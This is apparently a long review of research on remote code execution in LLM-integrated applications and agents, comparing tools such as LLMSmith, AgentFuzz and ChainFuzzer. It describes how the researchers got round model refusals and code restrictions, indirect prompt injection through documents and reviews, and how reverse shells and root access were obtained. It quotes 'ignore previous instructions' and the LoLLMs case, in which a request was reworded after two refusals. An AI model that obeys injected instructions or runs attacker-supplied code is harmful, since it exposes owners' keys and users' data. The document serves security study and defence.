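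LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws. The AgentFuzz paper attributes nine of these to indirect calls and 16 to LLMSmith's short list of sinks. AgentFuzz found 16 request-forgery, SQL and template flaws, so these are probably the ones LLMSmith was not designed to find. If so, LLMSmith found 10 of the 18 code and command flaws in AgentFuzz's results. For a study of RCE alone, this is a fairer figure than LLMSmith's stated recall of 28.6%, though it still means LLMSmith missed almost half.

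### How many flaws AgentFuzz missed

The AgentFuzz study reports a recall of 97%, or 34 of 35 flaws. Calculating recall requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knew for these agents, so Liu and colleagues used the number they had already found. They describe the 35 as every flaw that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith detected, but AgentFuzz also found all ten of LLMSmith's, so the tools found only 34 between them. The researchers probably found the remaining one by hand.

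They found it while checking a random sample of 83 of the locations that AgentFuzz had passed as safe:

- At 78 locations, users could not control what reached the sink.
- At four, the developers' checks kept harmful input out.
- One was a real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed.

The missed flaw was in Devika, an agent that writes software. Devika stored the attacker's text after the first message and passed it to the sink only after a second one. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, so it could not have found this one.

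AgentFuzz passed 794 locations as safe (828 minus 34). If 1 in 83 of these is vulnerable, as in the sample, AgentFuzz missed about 10 flaws in total. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only one case, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 50.

AgentFuzz's recall would be 97% if it missed only the one known flaw, 77% (34 of 44) if it missed 10, and 40% if it missed 50. The published figure is therefore the highest that the sample allows. All of these estimates exclude flaws that involve functions not on AgentFuzz's list.

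The team considered it infeasible to review all 828 locations by hand, but a sample of even 300 would have narrowed the range considerably. Similar studies should allow time for a larger sample, because the number of missed flaws affects the final rate as much as the number found.

#### A test on flaws that were already known

In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues tested recall by running three tools on 35 known flaws they had collected, a different set from AgentFuzz's 35. Their own tool, TaintP2X, found 27 (77%), LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7.

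AgentFuzz's 20% here is far below its 97%, partly because neither LLMSmith nor AgentFuzz could automatically set up a test environment for many of the cases. The known flaws also included reading and writing files, which AgentFuzz's list leaves out. The 20% is therefore weak evidence of how well AgentFuzz searches an agent that is running properly, but it does show that much of its success may depend on people preparing each agent by hand, as the AgentFuzz team did.

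TaintP2X analyses code without running it, so it needs no test environment. It treats replies from 97 common model interfaces as untrusted and traces whether they can reach any of 236 dangerous functions. A language model then discards paths where the prompt is fixed or the application checks the data properly.

This makes much larger surveys possible. He and colleagues scanned 4,772 repositories and reported 101 paths in 75 projects, 74 of them for code or command injection. The 75 projects are 1.6% of the repositories, far below AgentFuzz's 70%, but the two samples have little in common. Developers had confirmed only seven of the 101 paths, so although the others may be real, the 1.6% is not a measured rate of exploitable projects.

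### Agent Audit and unsafe configuration

LLMSmith and AgentFuzz follow function calls, so they do not look for problems in an agent's configuration files. An MCP server's settings may give a model access to the whole disk, or a developer may have left a password in a file. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a static tool that checks for these problems as well as dangerous code.

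Agent Audit sends each file to a scanner for its type:

- One looks in Python code for paths to dangerous functions.
- One looks for passwords and access keys.
- One reads MCP settings in nine formats.
- One looks for excessive privileges, such as permission to run commands as an administrator without a password.

Agent Audit's Python scanner treats a function's inputs and the model's replies as untrusted, then checks whether they can reach a sink within the same function. It gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 if the model can use the function as a tool and at 0.55 in ordinary code. If the code appears to check the input, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers 0.90 to 0.18. It hides findings that score below 0.30.

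This reduces false alarms but could hide real flaws. For example, Agent Audit accepts a type check on the input as a safeguard, but confirming that an input is text would not make it safe to pass to `eval`.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of the flaws and made six false reports, so its recall was 95% and its precision 87%. The general-purpose security scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11 flaws, respectively, and made no false reports.

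Only 19 of the benchmark's 42 flaws are in its category for injection and remote code execution, and Agent Audit found all 19. Much of its lead over Semgrep comes from the other categories, such as MCP settings, where Semgrep found nothing. The same team wrote the tool and the benchmark, so a test on flaws collected by other people would be more convincing.

Agent Audit's main advantage is speed. It scans about 22,000 lines in under a second, so a developer could run it after every change. But it does not run the code it scans or follow data from one function to another. It could flag `exec` inside LangChain's Python tool, but it could not trace the path back to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which LLMSmith does.

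A later comparison suggests these limits matter. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on Langflow and counted only flaws they could trigger in the running software. Agent Audit found none, AgentFuzz found three, and their own tool, AgentLens, found 11.

AgentLens maps an agent's parts, known weaknesses and defences, then tests possible attack paths through conversations of several messages, so it can look for flaws that no single prompt would trigger. Lv and colleagues count several kinds of security violation, so the 11 are not all RCE. A test on one application is not enough to rank the tools, but it is a good reason not to treat a static warning as a confirmed flaw.

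### ChainFuzzer and flaws across several tools

AgentFuzz looks for one tool that passes untrusted text to a sink. An agent can also be unsafe because of how its tools work together. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a script, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they let whoever wrote the script run code on the agent's computer.

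*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for finding such combinations. The program first looks for tools that contain a sink and keeps only those whose input can reach it. The LLMSmith team did this data-flow check by hand, although ChainFuzzer has to do it only within individual tools.

It then works backwards through the tools. It links two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or saves data the other can read later. These rules produce many chains that no real task would need, so a language model removes the implausible ones. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found 183 (91.5%) correct from beginning to end.

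An agent may not follow a chain even when the chain is correct, so ChainFuzzer writes a request, records which tools the agent uses, and repairs the request at the point where the agent left the chain. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row. In the sample of 200 chains, first drafts led the agent through the full chain in 27% of runs, and repaired requests did so in 95%.

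Finally, ChainFuzzer puts a test attack in either the user's request or outside content such as a web page. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries other forms of the same attack.

The team tested 20 open-source projects, 13 of which were also in the AgentFuzz study. Together they had 998 tools, 199 of which contained a usable sink. ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 projects, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Of the 365 flaws, 121 were command injection and 79 were code injection, so 200 (55%) involved running code or commands. In 140 of the 365, the attack came indirectly, through outside content.

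ChainFuzzer found 365 flaws, more than the number of tools with sinks, so it must have counted some tools once for each chain that led to them. A developer who secured one such tool might remove several flaws at once. The increase from AgentFuzz's 34 flaws therefore does not mean that agents became ten times less secure. The 63 flaws that needed only one tool are closer to what AgentFuzz counts, but the two studies also used different projects, software versions and models. ChainFuzzer's agents ran on GPT-5.1 and AgentFuzz's on GPT-4o.

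The standard of proof also varied within the study. For code injection, Wu and colleagues required the test code to have a visible effect. For command injection, they required only that text under the attacker's control reach a function that runs commands, so a sandbox could still have made some of those 121 commands harmless. They also did not test ChainFuzzer on a set of known flaws, so its recall is unknown.

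## Confirming that a running application executes code

A call chain shows that an application could run a program written by a model. To find out whether a live application does so, a tester has to ask it to run something and look at the reply. The reply can mislead, because a language model can write text that looks like a program's output even when no program has run.

A language model can invent the output of code that never ran, an error called hallucination. Liu and colleagues encountered this early in their LLMSmith tests, when they asked an application to print lines 5 to 10 of a file called `test.py` and it returned odd-looking output. They contacted the developer, reviewed the code, and found that the application could not run code.

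Many simple checks fail because a model can produce the expected output without running code. If a tester asks for the result of a Python program that adds 1 and 2, a model will output 3 with or without an interpreter. Asking for a list of the files on the server is not much better, because a model can generate a plausible list based on what Python projects typically contain.

### LLMSmith's staged test

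LLMSmith controls a web browser, so it can type prompts and click buttons as a visitor would. It takes each application through up to six stages:

1. Ask for a simple calculation or a line of printed text. This finds applications that have broken down or do not accept a visitor's own prompts.
2. Ask for three results that a model should not be able to work out unaided. The application passes if at least two are right.
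3. Ask the application to run a harmless operating-system command, such as one that lists files.
4. If the command fails, try again with techniques for getting past the model's instructions or a restriction on the code.
5. Ask for a command that sends a request over the internet to a machine the testers control, and watch for the request to arrive.
6. Ask the application to download and run a script that opens a reverse shell.

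If an application fails one of the first two stages, a person checks whether LLMSmith has used it correctly and may reword the prompts.

The second stage checks for hallucination with three tasks. One is to compute the hash of a random string. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole result, so a model cannot get close by guessing. Another is to decode a string in base85, which writes every four bytes of data as five characters. The last is a calculation with two multiplications, a division and an addition, on numbers of up to eight digits.

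The fifth stage provides a different kind of evidence, an incoming request. A model cannot contact another computer merely by writing text, so the request shows that some software acted on what the model wrote. The test also works when an application runs a program but never displays its output.

The commands in the third stage do not harm the server, but one can expose its owner's secrets by printing the environment variables, where most of the applications kept the API key for their paid model. An authorised test can get equally good evidence from a command that reveals nothing secret, such as one that computes the hash of a fresh random string.

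### How many applications passed each stage

| Result | Applications | Share of the 51 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the computation test | 20 | 39.2% |
| Ran the testers' commands (RCE) | 16 | 31.4% |
| Sent a request to the testers' machine | 16 | 31.4% |

Stopping after the computation test would have given a rate of 39% instead of 31%. Liu and colleagues do not account for the four applications that passed that test but did not have RCE. Two of them were probably the applications that run code in the visitor's browser, since a browser can also compute a hash.

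All 16 applications that ran commands could also reach the internet. None had a firewall rule or sandbox setting that blocked requests to unfamiliar machines, although most data-analysis tools have little reason to contact them. This access makes the flaw more serious, because an attacker can send data out or open a reverse shell. The team opened a reverse shell on 14 of the 16.

The sixteen applications differed in how hard they were to attack:

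- Seven ran the commands when the team simply asked.
- Seven did so only after the team had talked the model past its instructions.
- Two did so only after the team had evaded a restriction on the code.

An attacker can bypass a model's instructions by wording the request so that the model doesn't follow the developer's rules or its own safety training. To evade a code restriction, the attacker writes a program that reaches a forbidden function by a route the restriction does not cover. The team borrowed ideas for this from hacking competitions, where escaping a restricted version of Python is a common puzzle.

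Without these techniques, the team would have found RCE in seven applications (14%). The published rate therefore depends partly on the testers' skill and persistence. A test that uses only plain requests is likely to miss applications that a determined attacker could exploit.

The amount of persuasion an attack needs depends partly on the framework. Of the 17 framework flaws in the LLMSmith study that work through prompts, 11 required the team to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. None of the four in LangChain did. PandasAI puts the user's question inside a long template about the table, which tends to draw the model's attention away from a short attack. It also checks the code before running it, and the team had to get past both obstacles to run commands.

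The developers wrote the template to help the model answer questions, and its protective effect was accidental. They could lose that effect just as easily by shortening the template or switching to a model that follows short requests more reliably.

### Why the attack failed on 34 applications

The team could not exploit 34 of the 51 applications, for these reasons:

| Reason | White-box | Black-box | Total |
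|---|---|---|---|
| The application broke down | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| It could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| It restricted what visitors could ask | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It protected the server from the code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 24 | 34 |

Only five of the 34 failures clearly came from a limit that stopped the attack on a working application that could run code. This count assumes that all three applications with restricted prompts could run code. The 13 broken applications provide no evidence either way.

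Ten applications were safe from this attack because they had no way to execute code. This was unexpected for one of them, which the team had chosen because its source code contained a risky function. The website may have been running a different version of the code, or may never have used that function.

Restricting prompts can work well if an application needs to answer only a few kinds of question. Visitors who can only choose from a menu cannot type an attack. The protection is weaker if the application also accepts files, because an attacker can put the text in a spreadsheet instead.

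The "other" group includes applications that limit queries or what a user may do. A patient attacker, or one with a paid account, might get further than the researchers did.

#### Running the code in the visitor's browser

The two protected applications used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in a web browser. The server still passes the question to the model, but the program that comes back runs on the visitor's own computer, inside the browser's sandbox. A visitor who persuades the model to write a malicious program attacks only their own browser. The server never executes the program, so this path does not allow RCE on the server.

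The method has drawbacks. Pyodide supports only some Python libraries, and a model may write code that needs an unsupported one. The first visit can also be very slow, because the browser may have to download a whole Python interpreter. Liu and colleagues think these drawbacks, together with developers' lack of interest in security, explain why they found only two such applications.

Users may still be at risk. If a stranger's spreadsheet leads the model to write a malicious program, the program runs in the browser of whoever opened the spreadsheet. It might read data on the web page, depending on how the developer has connected Pyodide to the page.

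A tester should also check where Pyodide is running, because it does not always run in the visitor's browser. Documentation from EmbeddedLLM, which makes software for running models, describes a code interpreter that runs Pyodide in a service on the operator's machine. Programs in it cannot read the machine's files directly, but they can send web requests unless the operator restricts them.

### Whether the computation test still works

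LLMSmith's second stage assumes that a model cannot get the answers without running code, and that any such code runs on the application's server. Both assumptions were reasonable in 2023 but are no longer safe.

Newer models can write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Multiplying large numbers and decoding base85 take only ordinary arithmetic, so a model that works carefully may get both right without an interpreter. It would then pass LLMSmith's test, which requires only two correct answers out of three. Computing a modern hash without an interpreter is much harder because it takes thousands of exact steps. A tester today should therefore require a correct hash, and should use a new random string each time so that the answer cannot be in the model's training data.

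The second assumption is the bigger problem, because model providers now run code themselves. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a service in which Claude models write programs and run them in a container that Anthropic hosts. The results come back in the same exchange as the model's answer, so the application does not have to execute anything. Claude uses the tool for difficult calculations and explicit requests to run code, which are what a tester would send. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a similar service, in which the model writes Python that runs in a virtual machine provided by OpenAI.

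An application that uses either service can return a correct hash even if it has no interpreter of its own. Its developer may not have asked for code execution, because Anthropic's newer web search tool can start it automatically so that Claude can filter the search results with a program.

A correct hash shows only that code ran somewhere, but the computation test can still help rule out code execution. If an application repeatedly fails to produce a correct hash, it probably does not run code that visitors ask for, though the model may have refused or the application may hide the output.

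Where the code runs matters for a survey because running code in a provider's container is usually not a flaw. *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, 2024) quotes the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. The rules describe running code inside the sandbox as "an intended product feature". Anyone who believes they have run code outside it must include in their report the output of a command that identifies the operating system.

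### What would show whose machine ran the code

OpenAI's rule suggests checking whether a command's output matches OpenAI's sandbox. In November 2024, the sandbox reported an operating-system kernel dated 2016 and a user account called `sandbox`. A tester's command that returned those details had run on OpenAI's machine, not on the application's server. Such details change over time, and a model can invent them, so a tester needs a recent description of the sandbox and at least one other check.

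The format of a reply is weak evidence of where code ran. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests between applications and models. According to its guide *Code Interpreter*, it can intercept a call to OpenAI's code interpreter and run the program in a different sandbox. The response looks the same to the application, so even a developer who reads the application's own records could be wrong about which machine ran the code.

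An outgoing request is also less conclusive than it was, because it may come from a sandbox hosted by the model's provider instead of the application's server. Anthropic's container has no internet access, but OpenAI lets developers choose the network access of the sandboxes it hosts. Some applications give the model a tool for fetching web pages, which can contact the tester's address without running any code.

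If the request came from an internet address that belongs to the application's server, the provider's sandbox probably did not send it. But many servers in a cloud data centre may share one outgoing address, and an application may route its traffic through another company.

An authorised tester can get much better evidence with the owner's help. The owner could put a file containing a random string on the application's server without giving it to the model. The tester then asks the application to run a program that reads the file and returns the hash of its contents. A correct hash is evidence that the program ran on the application's server, because a model cannot guess the string and a provider's container does not hold the file.

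If the application has its own sandbox, the owner can put one file inside it and another outside. A program that can read only the inner file has run where the developer intended, while one that can read the outer file has escaped. The owner could then check the process logs for which program started, under which account and when, to rule out the possibility that the model had used an ordinary file-reading tool.

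An outside researcher who cannot get this help can still report results in a cautious category, "code ran, location unknown", which is better than counting every correct hash as RCE.

The problem probably has little effect on LLMSmith's figure. Thirteen of the 16 applications with RCE were white-box, so the team could read how they executed code. The problem would affect a survey of black-box applications in 2026 much more.

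### AgentFuzz's exploitation check

For AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues ran the agents on their own machines, so they knew where any code was running. They still had to check whether a model that relayed AgentFuzz's harmless test values would also relay malicious ones.

The team therefore replaced each harmless value with a malicious one. They added text to persuade the model to ignore its instructions and, where necessary, evaded code restrictions with the same kinds of techniques as LLMSmith. They checked each result by hand and found that all 34 flaws were exploitable. Fourteen required persuasion and five required evading a code restriction, with two requiring both. The other 17 required neither.

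The study's appendix lists the techniques for each flaw, which makes it possible to separate the types:

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Needed persuasion | Needed code evasion | Needed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or command injection | 18 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Template injection | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Server-side request forgery | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| SQL injection | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 14 | 5 | 17 |

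All the cases that needed persuasion were flaws that can run code or commands. The most likely reason is that a request to fetch a web page or look something up in a database seems ordinary, while a request to open a connection to a stranger's computer does not. Two-thirds of the code and command flaws (12 of 18) depended on getting round the model's caution. For someone interested only in RCE, this figure is more relevant than the overall 14 out of 34, which understates the importance of that caution.

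The agents' developers also relied on the model to refuse risky requests. In TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, the model has standing instructions to reject requests that may be a security risk. Liu and colleagues got past those instructions and a restriction on the code. They found that developers often wrote such instructions where an ordinary check in the code would have been suitable.

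The check shows that an attacker could exploit all 34 flaws when every agent used GPT-4o with its randomness setting at zero. The team does not report how many attempts each attack took, so the check does not show how often an attack would succeed. It also does not show whether the attacks would work with another model.

### How much the result depends on the model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this directly by keeping the application the same and changing the model. Their August 2026 study covers server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chose, so its percentages are not rates of remote code execution. But both attacks require a model to pass a harmful request to a tool, so the variation between models is still relevant.

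TicketOracle is a deliberately vulnerable application whose assistant answers questions about concerts. The assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model gives it. The application's server also runs an administrative service that the tool can reach but outsiders cannot. An attacker who can talk to the assistant therefore tries to make it contact that service.

In four scenarios, the attacker typed into the chat box and tried to:

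- find out whether a service was running on the server
- read private user records
- change or delete data
- make a change through an address that returns an empty reply

The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. For the last scenario, they could not judge success from the assistant's answer, so they checked a log on the server.

| Model | Find a service | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply |
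|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks on the same flaw succeeded every time with Llama and never with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The average success rate across the models was 51%, which is a poor estimate for any one of them.

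Testing only one kind of request could also mislead. GPT-oss never revealed the user records, but it changed data in all ten attempts. Someone who had only tried to get the records would have concluded that the model was safe in this application.

In the fifth scenario, the attack was indirect: the attacker hid instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when another user asked about the concert. Under the original instructions, the attack worked six times out of ten with Llama, five times with GPT-oss and never with the other five models.

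The researchers then gave the assistant a list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others. This stopped every attack through the chat box. In the indirect scenario, successful attacks fell from five to none with GPT-oss but rose from six to ten with Llama. The stricter instructions may not have caused the increase, because the researchers had also changed the attack to use a new review, which contained a claim that the list had been extended. Still, putting the list only in the prompt did not protect an application using Llama. A check in the code that fetches the address would not depend on the model.

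#### What ten attempts can show

An attack that fails ten times may still work. If the attempts were independent, ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can try hundreds of times could succeed even if the rate were much lower.

The researchers made all ten attempts in a single conversation, so the attempts were not independent: the model could see its earlier responses. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave long explanations for its first refusals and almost one-word answers by the end. A model that complied once might be more likely to comply again. Starting a new conversation for each attempt would give a better estimate of how often the attack works on a model that has not yet seen it.

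The definition of success may also exclude some successful requests. In every scenario except the one with an empty reply, an attempt counted as a failure if the model contacted the address but didn't repeat the data to the user, even though the server had sent the forged request. A study of RCE should avoid this by checking what ran on the server instead of relying on the model's answer.

The researchers report that simple attacks such as "ignore previous instructions" no longer worked reliably on the newer, more cautious models. They did not develop stronger attacks, since that was not their aim. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore apply to fairly basic attacks.

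A survey should record the exact model behind each application, if the owner will disclose it, along with the date and the number of attempts. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change in the rate comes from safer applications or more cautious models. An owner can switch models by editing one setting. If the new model is cheaper but less cautious, an application that passed last month's test may fail this month's, even though its code hasn't changed.

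### A review with access to the source code

Include Security's review of a Consumer Reports prototype shows what a tester can learn from reading code. The prototype was meant to let users ask questions about product ratings in plain English, such as which lightweight snowblower scored highest. At first, the reviewers had only a description of the system's architecture. They learned that one component wrote and ran code, searched public databases for known flaws in it, and found nothing on the first page of results.

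When they could read the source code, they identified the component as LangChain's dataframe agent and found its CVE entry. They looked for the fix itself rather than trusting the recommended upgrade. They found a function that appeared to clean the model's code before running it, but it only removed spaces, formatting marks and the word "python" from around the code, so it didn't stop harmful commands.

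The project's history shows why. Developers had discussed several real fixes, including a restricted version of Python and a separate container. After the discussions stopped, a bot that tidies the project's issue list closed three of the issues without a solution. LangChain's developers later moved the component to the experimental directory and described the change as retiring it.

The reviewers also found that a published example of the attack still worked on the latest version of LangChain, although the example's source, the vulnerability database of the security company Snyk, listed the flaw as fixed. Consumer Reports does not describe an attack on its own prototype, so the case is evidence that a real application had a working path for the attack, but not that the attack was completed on it.

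That was enough to decide whether to keep the component, because the prototype's developers controlled the code and could remove the path without proving that a stranger could use it. They reconsidered whether they needed a Python interpreter and began trying other ways to answer users' questions.

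## What attackers could take or control

A single harmless command can prove remote code execution (RCE), but the damage depends on what an attacker can reach from there. In the LLMSmith survey, Liu and colleagues sorted the 17 applications they exploited into four levels: SQL injection, limited RCE, a reverse shell and root. Limited RCE lets the attacker run certain code or operating-system commands. Root is the administrator account, which can read and change almost everything on a system.

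They count one application at the first level, 16 at the second, 14 at the third and four at the fourth. The last three counts overlap, because every application that gave the team a shell had also run its commands. Counting each application once, at the highest level the team reached, gives figures that add up to 17:

| Highest level reached | White-box | Black-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
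| Commands, but no reverse shell | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverse shell, but not root | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Root | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 17 |

Only two of the 16 applications with "limited RCE" did not also give the attacker a shell, and the study does not explain why. Both could send requests to the internet, so the cause may have been something smaller than blocked internet access, such as a missing program or a disk that the application could not write to.

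### What each level gives an attacker

With SQL injection, the attacker can do whatever the application's database account is allowed to do. The harm is slight if the account can only read a table of product ratings, but it may be severe if the account can delete customer records, even though the attacker never controls the server.

An attacker who can run commands can usually read everything the application can read. The API key for the paid model is an obvious target, because anyone who copies it can use the model at the owner's expense until the owner cancels the key. *LLM4Shell* (Liu and Li, 2024), a conference talk about the LLMSmith work, also lists private keys for Amazon's cloud service and login details for other machines as targets. A cloud key may be worth much more than a model key, since it can give access to storage and servers that the attacked application never used.

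The attacker can also copy the source code. For a black-box application, this reveals code and prompts that the company never published. The attacker can then search the code for further flaws, as the LLMSmith team could with white-box applications.

Attackers can also get such secrets without RCE. *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* (Nastaj, 2024) reviews reports from Huntr, a platform that pays for flaws found in AI software. It describes a chatbot, ChuanhuChatGPT, that returned its configuration file, including its OpenAI key, in response to an ordinary web request. AgentFuzz found no flaws in the same application, but it looks for dangerous function calls and would not detect a badly protected file.

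A reverse shell makes the attack much more reliable. Without one, the attacker has to get every command through the model, which may refuse or rewrite it. Once the shell is open, commands no longer go through the model.

An ordinary reverse shell ends when the connection breaks or the server restarts. To keep access, the attacker has to leave a backdoor, such as a program that reconnects by itself. Liu and colleagues, who describe a reverse shell as persistent control, opened theirs by downloading scripts to live servers and running them. They do not report that any shell survived a restart.

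Root access removes most remaining limits on the attacker, who can then read other accounts' files, install programs that run whenever the machine starts, and alter logs that might reveal the break-in.

### Two explanations for the root cases

Liu and colleagues give two different explanations of how an attacker could gain root access in the four applications. In their results, they write that an attacker with an ordinary account could become root in all four by using SUID. SUID is a setting on Unix-like systems that makes a program run with the permissions of the file's owner instead of those of the person who started it. If root owns the file and an ordinary user can make the program run other commands, that user can become root.

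In their later analysis, however, they write that two of the four applications were already running as root and only the other two had unsafe SUID settings. In their slides, Liu and Li attribute root access in all four to SUID.

The later analysis is probably right, because it is more specific and the shorter versions could easily be simplifications. The total is four either way, but the owners made different mistakes. Two needed to move the application to an account with fewer privileges, while the other two had already done that and needed to correct a file setting.

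### Which attacks the team carried out

The study describes many more attacks than the team tried on public websites. The researchers tested some on live applications and others on copies they installed themselves, and they only argued that the rest would work.

| Claimed attack | Evidence | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Making the database run commands | Live | 1 application |
| Running operating-system commands | Live | 16 applications |
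| Opening a reverse shell | Live | 14 applications |
| Gaining root | Live | 4 applications, but unclear whether the team used root access or only found a way to get it |
| Reading the owner's API key | Live, in part | The test commands included one that prints environment variables, but the study gives no count of exposed keys |
| Replacing the answers that other users see | Local copy | Shown on an altered application |
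| Stealing API keys that users type in | Local copy | Shown on an altered application |
| Showing users a phishing page | Local copy | Shown on an altered application |
| Stealing users' prompts and uploaded files | Argued | Would work in the same way as stealing their keys |
| Running up charges on a stolen key | Argued | No reported attempt |
| Keeping access after a restart | Argued | No reported attempt |
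| Gaining root through a flaw in the operating system's core | Argued | No reported attempt |

Liu and colleagues call their local attacks "practical real-world attacks" because they targeted a real application's code. They ran that code on their own machine to avoid disturbing the public service, so the results don't show that LLMSmith was used to steal users' keys from live websites.

The AgentFuzz results all belong in the local group, and Liu and colleagues used no real users' data.

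### How one visitor's attack reaches later visitors

An attacker who only manipulates the model usually affects nobody else, because each visitor has a separate conversation. An attacker who gains remote code execution (RCE) can also affect other visitors, because they all use the same program on the same server.

If the account that runs the model's code is allowed to change the file that holds the application's main program, an attacker can alter the application for every visitor. The attacker asks a question that leads the model to write code that adds a few lines to that file. The change takes effect when the server next loads the file and remains after the attacker leaves.

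Liu and colleagues made three such changes to their local copies:

- They replaced the application's answers. A user who asked about a spreadsheet received "I don't know!" instead of a description. An attacker could insert false information or harmful links in the same way.
- They copied users' API keys. Many applications ask visitors to supply their own key for the model. The altered program sent each key to the attacker and then worked normally, so neither the user nor the owner had an obvious reason to suspect anything.
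- They added a phishing page. It told users that they needed a secret token, which they could get by downloading a file. In a real attack the file would be malware, and the application would not work for anyone who refused.

Besides RCE, these attacks require that the account has permission to change the application's files, that the server loads the changed version, and that visitors share that copy. Starting a fresh copy for each visitor would stop the change from spreading, and reinstalling the application's code at every restart would eventually remove it. The study does not report how many of the 16 live applications met these conditions, so 16 is an upper limit on the number vulnerable to these attacks.

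### Two complete chains in LoLLMs

Two documented attacks on LoLLMs, the program whose calculator was described earlier, began with a prompt and ended with the attacker getting a shell.

The first came through the Huntr bounty platform and has the identifier CVE-2024-1602. As Nastaj describes it, the attack begins with a document and the attacker never talks to the model:

1. The attacker hides a short browser script in an ordinary-looking document.
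2. The victim uploads the document to LoLLMs and asks for a summary.
3. The model repeats the script in its answer.
4. LoLLMs displays the answer without making the script harmless, so the victim's browser runs it.
5. The script sends a request to the LoLLMs endpoint that executes code.
6. The endpoint runs the attacker's program, which opens a reverse shell.

In the published example, LoLLMs was running on the victim's own computer. The attacker would therefore gain access to that computer rather than a company's server, and to any personal files the program could read.

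In this case, the model only copied text from the document to the web page and did not write the attacker's program. An unprotected endpoint then accepted a request that the user had not approved. Developers could have prevented the attack by cleaning the model's answer before displaying it or by making the endpoint reject such requests. Doing both would be safer, because another flaw might let a script reach the page by a different route.

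The second chain, CVE-2024-6982, starts in the chat box and uses the calculator flaw that Reiner reported to the developers. The developers had tried to make `eval` safe by removing Python's built-in functions and allowing only mathematical ones. Reiner tried a known technique for getting around that restriction, but the model flagged the request as suspicious and refused to send it to the calculator. A second attempt also failed. The third succeeded because Reiner presented the request as a harmless formatting task, and LoLLMs treated the formatted text in the model's answer as an instruction to run the calculator.

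Reiner first proved the attack on LoLLMs by creating a file, then demonstrated a reverse shell. The two refusals did not protect the application for long, because the attacker could try again. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### What a container prevents

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own list of running processes. If the container is set up properly, an attacker inside it cannot read the host machine's files or stop the host's programs. An attacker who becomes root inside the container does not automatically become root on the host.

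The protection a container gives depends greatly on what the owner puts in it. Some owners put the whole application in one container, while others use a separate container only for code that the model writes.

| What the attacker wants | Whole application in one container | Separate container for the model's code |
|---|---|---|
| The host's files | Protected | Protected |
| The application's API key | Exposed | Protected, unless the owner copies it in |
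| The application's source code | Exposed | Protected, unless the owner shares the folder |
| Other visitors' files | Exposed if the application stores them there | Protected if each visitor gets a new container |
| A connection to the internet | Available unless the owner blocks it | Available unless the owner blocks it |

If the whole application runs in one container, all three attacks on later visitors could still work, because the attacker's code shares that container with the main program. Liu and colleagues, the AgentFuzz team, add that an attacker could delete users' data from a connected database or overload the agent until it stopped working.

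A separate container is much better, but it isolates only the code that runs inside it. The AgentFuzz paper reports that some developers isolated their code-running tool but left dangerous functions outside the container, for example in the part of the program that interprets the model's replies.

Two vulnerabilities in AutoGPT could let an attacker run code outside the environment meant to contain it. In CVE-2024-1880, which Nastaj also found among the Huntr reports, the user asked AutoGPT only to repeat a sentence. The sentence contained an operating-system command, and AutoGPT passed it to a function that ran the command outside the intended sandbox. In the earlier CVE-2023-37273, code inside the container could overwrite the file that Docker, the container software, used to set up the container, and an attacker could use that file to break out.

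Containers also take time to start. Liu and colleagues report that AutoGPT ran considerably less efficiently because it used a separate container for each piece of code, which helps explain why developers avoid them.

The LLMSmith study does not say whether its 14 live shells were inside containers, which affects the claim that an attacker could take "full control" of the server. Several of the applications probably ran in containers, since the team looked for white-box applications on hosting services such as Streamlit, which commonly isolate customers from one another. For those applications, a shell or root access may have given control of one container and everything in it, but not of the physical machine or other customers' applications.

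### Opening shells on strangers' servers

Liu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they promptly reported every issue to the developers and did not publicly disclose the attack methods or results. The paper includes sample prompts for each stage of the test, so they presumably meant the methods they used against particular applications.

The statement does not mention permission from the owners or approval from an ethics board. It also does not say whether the team removed its scripts from the servers.

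#### The case for live proof

All 16 applications could contact unfamiliar machines, and four allowed root access. These are two of the team's more useful findings, and the team could not have made them from source code or a local copy alone, because both depend on how the owner set up the public server.

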